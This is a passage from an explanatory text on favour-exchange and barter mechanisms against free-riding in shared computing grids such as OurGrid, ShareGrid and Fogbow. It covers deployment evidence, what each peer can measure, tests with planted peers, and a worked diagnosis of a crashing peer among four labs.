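Cirne and colleagues could not observe the whole grid from one place, because each peer kept its own logs. They asked every lab for copies, but peers deleted old logs, so complete data began only in March 2005. A disk failure then destroyed the logs from mid-April to late July, leaving about ten weeks of data. Labs were lending machines to one another most of the time, and the numbers of peers and machines grew considerably between March and July.

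The published graphs show the numbers of peers, machines and machines on loan, which confirms that some labs had idle machines while others needed more. They do not show who borrowed the machines, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the lending went to free-riders.

The Register's *Brazilians go nuts for grid computing* (2007) reported that most OurGrid peers were still in Brazil, although labs abroad had begun to join. Hewlett-Packard, which helped develop OurGrid, had also tried a similar allocation rule in a commercial service for rendering animated films. Anglano, Canonico and colleagues (2008) reported in *Peer-to-Peer Desktop Grids in the Real World* that OurGrid's public grid had fewer machines than their own grid, which had 224. OurGrid's public grid already had a few hundred machines in 2006, so it had probably grown little, if at all.

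In 2009, small labs in EELA-2, a project linking research computing in Europe and Latin America, chose OurGrid because they could not maintain the more complex software that larger labs used. *A Symbiotic Deployment of a Service Grid and an Opportunistic Grid* (Brasileiro, 2009) also reports that users of the supported version had to check their own results. The team had built credibility-based checking but had not included it in that version. Open Hub's *OurGrid* page listed the code as inactive in February 2026, but this does not show whether or when the labs stopped lending.

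Some labs wanted more control than the protocol gave them, and a few dismayed the designers by asking to choose their partners or favour their friends. The ledger can handle this, because a lab that gets nothing back from a partner soon ranks that partner behind the others. But the requests suggest that personal ties mattered to some owners. Mowbray (2007), in *How web community organisation can help grid computing*, argues that OurGrid's community was crucial to its success. If so, the grid's survival is only weak evidence that the ledger kept people lending.

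### ShareGrid and the effect of a glut

ShareGrid, an Italian grid that ran on OurGrid's software, provides better figures. Anglano, Canonico and Guazzone (2010), who ran it, describe three years of operation in *The ShareGrid Peer-to-Peer Desktop Grid*. By the end of that period, it had 13 sites and over 250 machines. During part of 2009, they recorded the state of every machine each half hour. Excluding the summer holidays and a maintenance shutdown, on average 168 machines were available and only 26 were busy, some of them running second copies of the same tasks.

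When spare capacity is this plentiful, ranking does little to keep out free-riders. ShareGrid even served some researchers who had no machines to lend, using servers that a non-profit organisation provided for them. It probably kept going for other reasons: it had regional funding, its members were mostly university labs in the same part of Italy, and only authorised users could submit jobs.

Tasks sometimes waited even though machines were idle. In one test, Anglano and colleagues divided the rendering of 200 film frames into 200 tasks, but on average only about six ran at once. Many machines couldn't run the tasks because they lacked Linux or enough memory. Each task also had to copy about 50 megabytes of input from a single computer, which took 84% of the average task's time. When machines kept the input files for later tasks, copying fell to 4%. The best result improved from four times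 the speed of one fast computer to eight times, which no change to the ranking rule could have achieved.

Other faults could easily have been mistaken for uncooperative behaviour. A bug made whole peers vanish from the grid, along with all their machines, until the operators wrote a monitor that restarted them. The software also failed to detect activity on USB keyboards and mice, so it could lend out a computer while its owner was using it. The team fixed this on Windows by rewriting the detector. An owner who stops lending because of such a fault looks like a free-rider in the other peers' records.

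### Fogbow

The barter mechanism for the Fogbow cloud software has been tested in controlled experiments, including the 24-hour tests described earlier. Falcão, Brasileiro and colleagues (2018) report in *Implementação e Avaliação de um Mecanismo de Escambo para Promover Reciprocidade* that the results agreed with those of their simpler simulations.

In 2019, Monteiro built a version as a separate service. It connects to Fogbow through a replaceable driver, so other cloud software can use it too. If a borrower is within its limit but the lender's cloud is full, the lender takes machines back from peers with lower fairness ratios, one at a time, until the new request fits. As described, this procedure can interrupt several borrowers and still fail to free enough capacity. A safer procedure would first check whether the machines it can reclaim are enough.

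These projects show that the mechanism runs on real cloud software. They do not show whether independent owners would keep using it for months.

### Community networks and Petals

In a community network, residents build and run their own internet infrastructure. *Community Networks and Sustainability* (2017) surveys 15 of them, including one in Greece whose members also host games, libraries and monitoring tools. Members who already share equipment might be willing to share processors too, but their devices can differ greatly in computing power.

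*Understanding Collaboration in Volunteer Computing Systems* (Vega, Meseguer and colleagues) simulated 125 devices that lent one another processor slots. It compared rules that reward the amount a device lends with rules that reward effort, meaning the fraction of its available capacity that it lends. Under an effort rule, a laptop that lends one of its two free slots counts the same as a server that lends ten of twenty. Devices completed at least as many tasks under the effort rules, and those with few resources were no longer at a disadvantage. But an owner can fake effort by hiding capacity. If the server reports only ten free slots and lends all ten, it appears to be lending all its capacity.

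Petals, which shared hardware for AI inference, had no incentive scheme. Volunteers each hosted some layers of a large language model, and people could use the model without hosting anything. Such a system depends on generosity and has no balances to give early warning, so its operator needs to watch the number of hosts relative to demand.

### Credit shortages on private trackers

Private BitTorrent communities show the opposite problem, where members are willing to contribute but have too few opportunities to upload because nobody needs their help. Wicht and colleagues cite research on these "credit squeezes". Vega and colleagues cite studies finding that minimum upload ratios greatly increase supply, but also force people to keep sharing for long periods and disadvantage those with slow connections.

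Suppose 100 members each download 10 gigabytes, so uploads total 1,000 gigabytes. If ten members with fast connections supply 600, the other 90 can upload only 400 between them, or about 4.4 gigabytes each, which gives them an average upload-to-download ratio of 0.44. The typical slow member would then fall short of a required minimum of 0.5, even after leaving a computer on all day.

A record held in one place can also disappear. When police closed the music tracker OiNK in 2007, its members could not take their ratios to the communities that replaced it.

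### What each peer can measure

A peer can calculate its fairness ratio from its ledger, overall and with each partner. To calculate satisfaction, it must also log its requests, including those that nobody served. If it records the time, size and hardware requirements of each request, along with its own idle capacity, it can compare busy and quiet periods. It can also calculate how much it has lent to peers that have never lent anything in return.

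That last figure is not the free-rider share, ε, because a peer that has never repaid A may have lent plenty to C. Contention is also hard for a single peer to judge. When every lab lends in the four-lab example, each quiet lab receives requests for 160 processor-hours and offers 60, so contention appears to be 2.67. It is actually 1.33, because both quiet labs receive the same requests. An observer with every lab's logs can count each request once.

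An observer can also follow debts around a cycle and see whether newcomers are struggling everywhere or only with certain lenders. This requires the labs to agree on a common name for each peer, since a peer may use a different key with every partner. The observer should compare the two sides of each loan in completed tasks, because each lab's ledger measures loans in its own machine time. Free-riders may refuse to hand over their logs, but what they borrowed still appears in the lenders' logs.

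### Testing with planted peers

An operator can test the ranking, and check how the software behaves, by adding peers whose behaviour is known. Anglano and colleagues wrote in 2008 that OurGrid gives priority to the peer with the highest favour value, but in 2010 they wrote that it divides resources in proportion to those values. These rules can give quite different results.

With the members' consent, the operator can set up the following peers:

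- **A collaborator and a free-rider.** After the collaborator has had time to build up a record, both submit identical jobs at the same times. The collaborator should do better when machines are scarce. In a surplus both will get everything, which says nothing about the ranking.
- **An identity-changer.** This second free-rider takes a new key every day. It should do no better than the one that keeps its name.
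- **A newcomer.** It lends from its first day, and the operator records how long it takes to get the same service as the established collaborator.
- **A peer that fails.** The operator disconnects a collaborator for a few hours, then measures how long its partners take to serve it normally again.

If the collaborator has 75% of its requests met and the free-rider 50%, about 30 requests from each will separate the two rates by two standard errors. Separating 75% from 70% takes about 640 from each. These figures assume independent requests, so the operator should spread the requests over many days. The requests can be small jobs, and the operator can later give back the capacity they use.

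The test with a failing peer matters because a rule that forgives refusals may still not restore cooperation. In one of Vega and colleagues' strategies, a peer that has been refused for 15 rounds in a row treats its partner as a stranger and helps with probability one half. Otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. Suppose two such peers ask each other for help every round and have both been refusing for 15 rounds. There is a one-in-four chance that both now help, which restores the exchange, and the same chance that both refuse and wait another 15 rounds. Half the time only one helps, and the two then take turns helping and refusing indefinitely, because neither is refused 15 times in a row again. Overall, mutual help eventually returns in only a third of cases.

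Some problems appear only in real use. *A Deployment-First Methodology to Mechanism Design and Refinement in Distributed Systems* (2023) describes three mechanisms against free-riding in Tribler, a file-sharing program. The developers learned how to set certain parameters only after several rounds of deployment. They also found a bug involving database corruption on one version of Windows. In a favour-exchange network, a peer with a corrupted ledger could treat old partners as strangers, so peers should keep backups.

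### From symptom to remedy

Several failures produce the same fairness ratio or the same complaint from users, so an operator should confirm the cause before changing the rules.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness falls while satisfaction stays high | Free-riders are taking a surplus | In the hours of greatest loss, lenders request less than they offer | Limit how much each partner can borrow |
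| Newcomers lend but seldom get served | A large history term favours old partners, or lenders have cut strangers' limits | A planted newcomer loses machines to partners that the lender owes less, or gets nothing from idle machines | Reduce the history term, or reserve a little capacity for strangers |
| Two peers refuse each other after an error | Each has cut the other's limit to zero | Both logs show refusals starting after the same failure, with machines idle | Always offer a small minimum, and cut limits more slowly |
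| Debts between pairs keep growing, although each peer's total balance stays near zero | Favours are moving around a cycle | The chain of largest debts leads back to where it started | Let third parties repay favours, or use transferable credits |
| Machines stand idle beside unmet requests | Hardware doesn't match, data arrives slowly, limits are too low, or peers cannot reach one another | A small test job fails, or spends most of its time waiting for data | Repair the fault, keep input files on the machines, or raise the limits |
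| Willing lenders cannot earn credit | A few members meet most of the demand | Offers go unused while credits collect in a few accounts | Issue more credits, or reward availability |
| A free-rider gains by changing its name | Known debtors rank below strangers, or each new name brings an allowance | The planted identity-changer gets more than the other free-rider | Stop rankings at zero, and remove the allowance |

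### A diagnosis in the four labs

Suppose all four labs have been lending, and each has been receiving 120 processor-hours a day. B and C then begin to receive only 90 each, while A and D still receive 120. For simplicity, lenders continue to split their capacity evenly. The daily dealings with D, in processor-hours, are now as follows.

| Lab | Received from D | Lent to D | Ratio | How D appears |
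|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | A reliable partner |
| B | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | A partner that repays half |
| C | 0 | 30 | 0 | A free-rider |

All three ledgers are correct, but none is enough on its own to identify the problem. An observer who combines the logs by period finds that D still lends 60 processor-hours every morning, half to A and half to B. In the afternoon, when it used to lend to B and C, it lends nothing. B and C request 160 processor-hours in that period and receive only the 60 that A offers, so 100 go unmet.

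D is therefore not a free-rider in the usual sense, but its absence in the afternoon has several possible causes, so the operator asks for D's log. If the log shows D's own jobs running, D's demand has changed and it has nothing to spare. If D received the requests but its machines did not meet their requirements, D's hardware is the problem. If suitable machines were idle and D ignored the requests, D is withholding capacity.

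In this case, the log shows ten idle processors and no incoming requests after noon. A test job sent to D at 9 a.m. succeeds, but one sent at 2 p.m. gets no reply. D's peer software has been crashing at noon and restarting overnight, much like the vanishing peers on ShareGrid.

If a monitor restarts the software immediately, it restores 60 processor-hours. Unmet requests in the afternoon fall from 100 to 40, and B and C each receive 120 a day again. The repair is more urgent if C sets a separate limit for each partner. Once C starts cutting D's limit from 60 processor-hours by 3 a day, the limit reaches D's usual 30 after ten days and zero after twenty. D loses nothing if the software is repaired within the first ten days, but after twenty C will refuse a partner that can repay.
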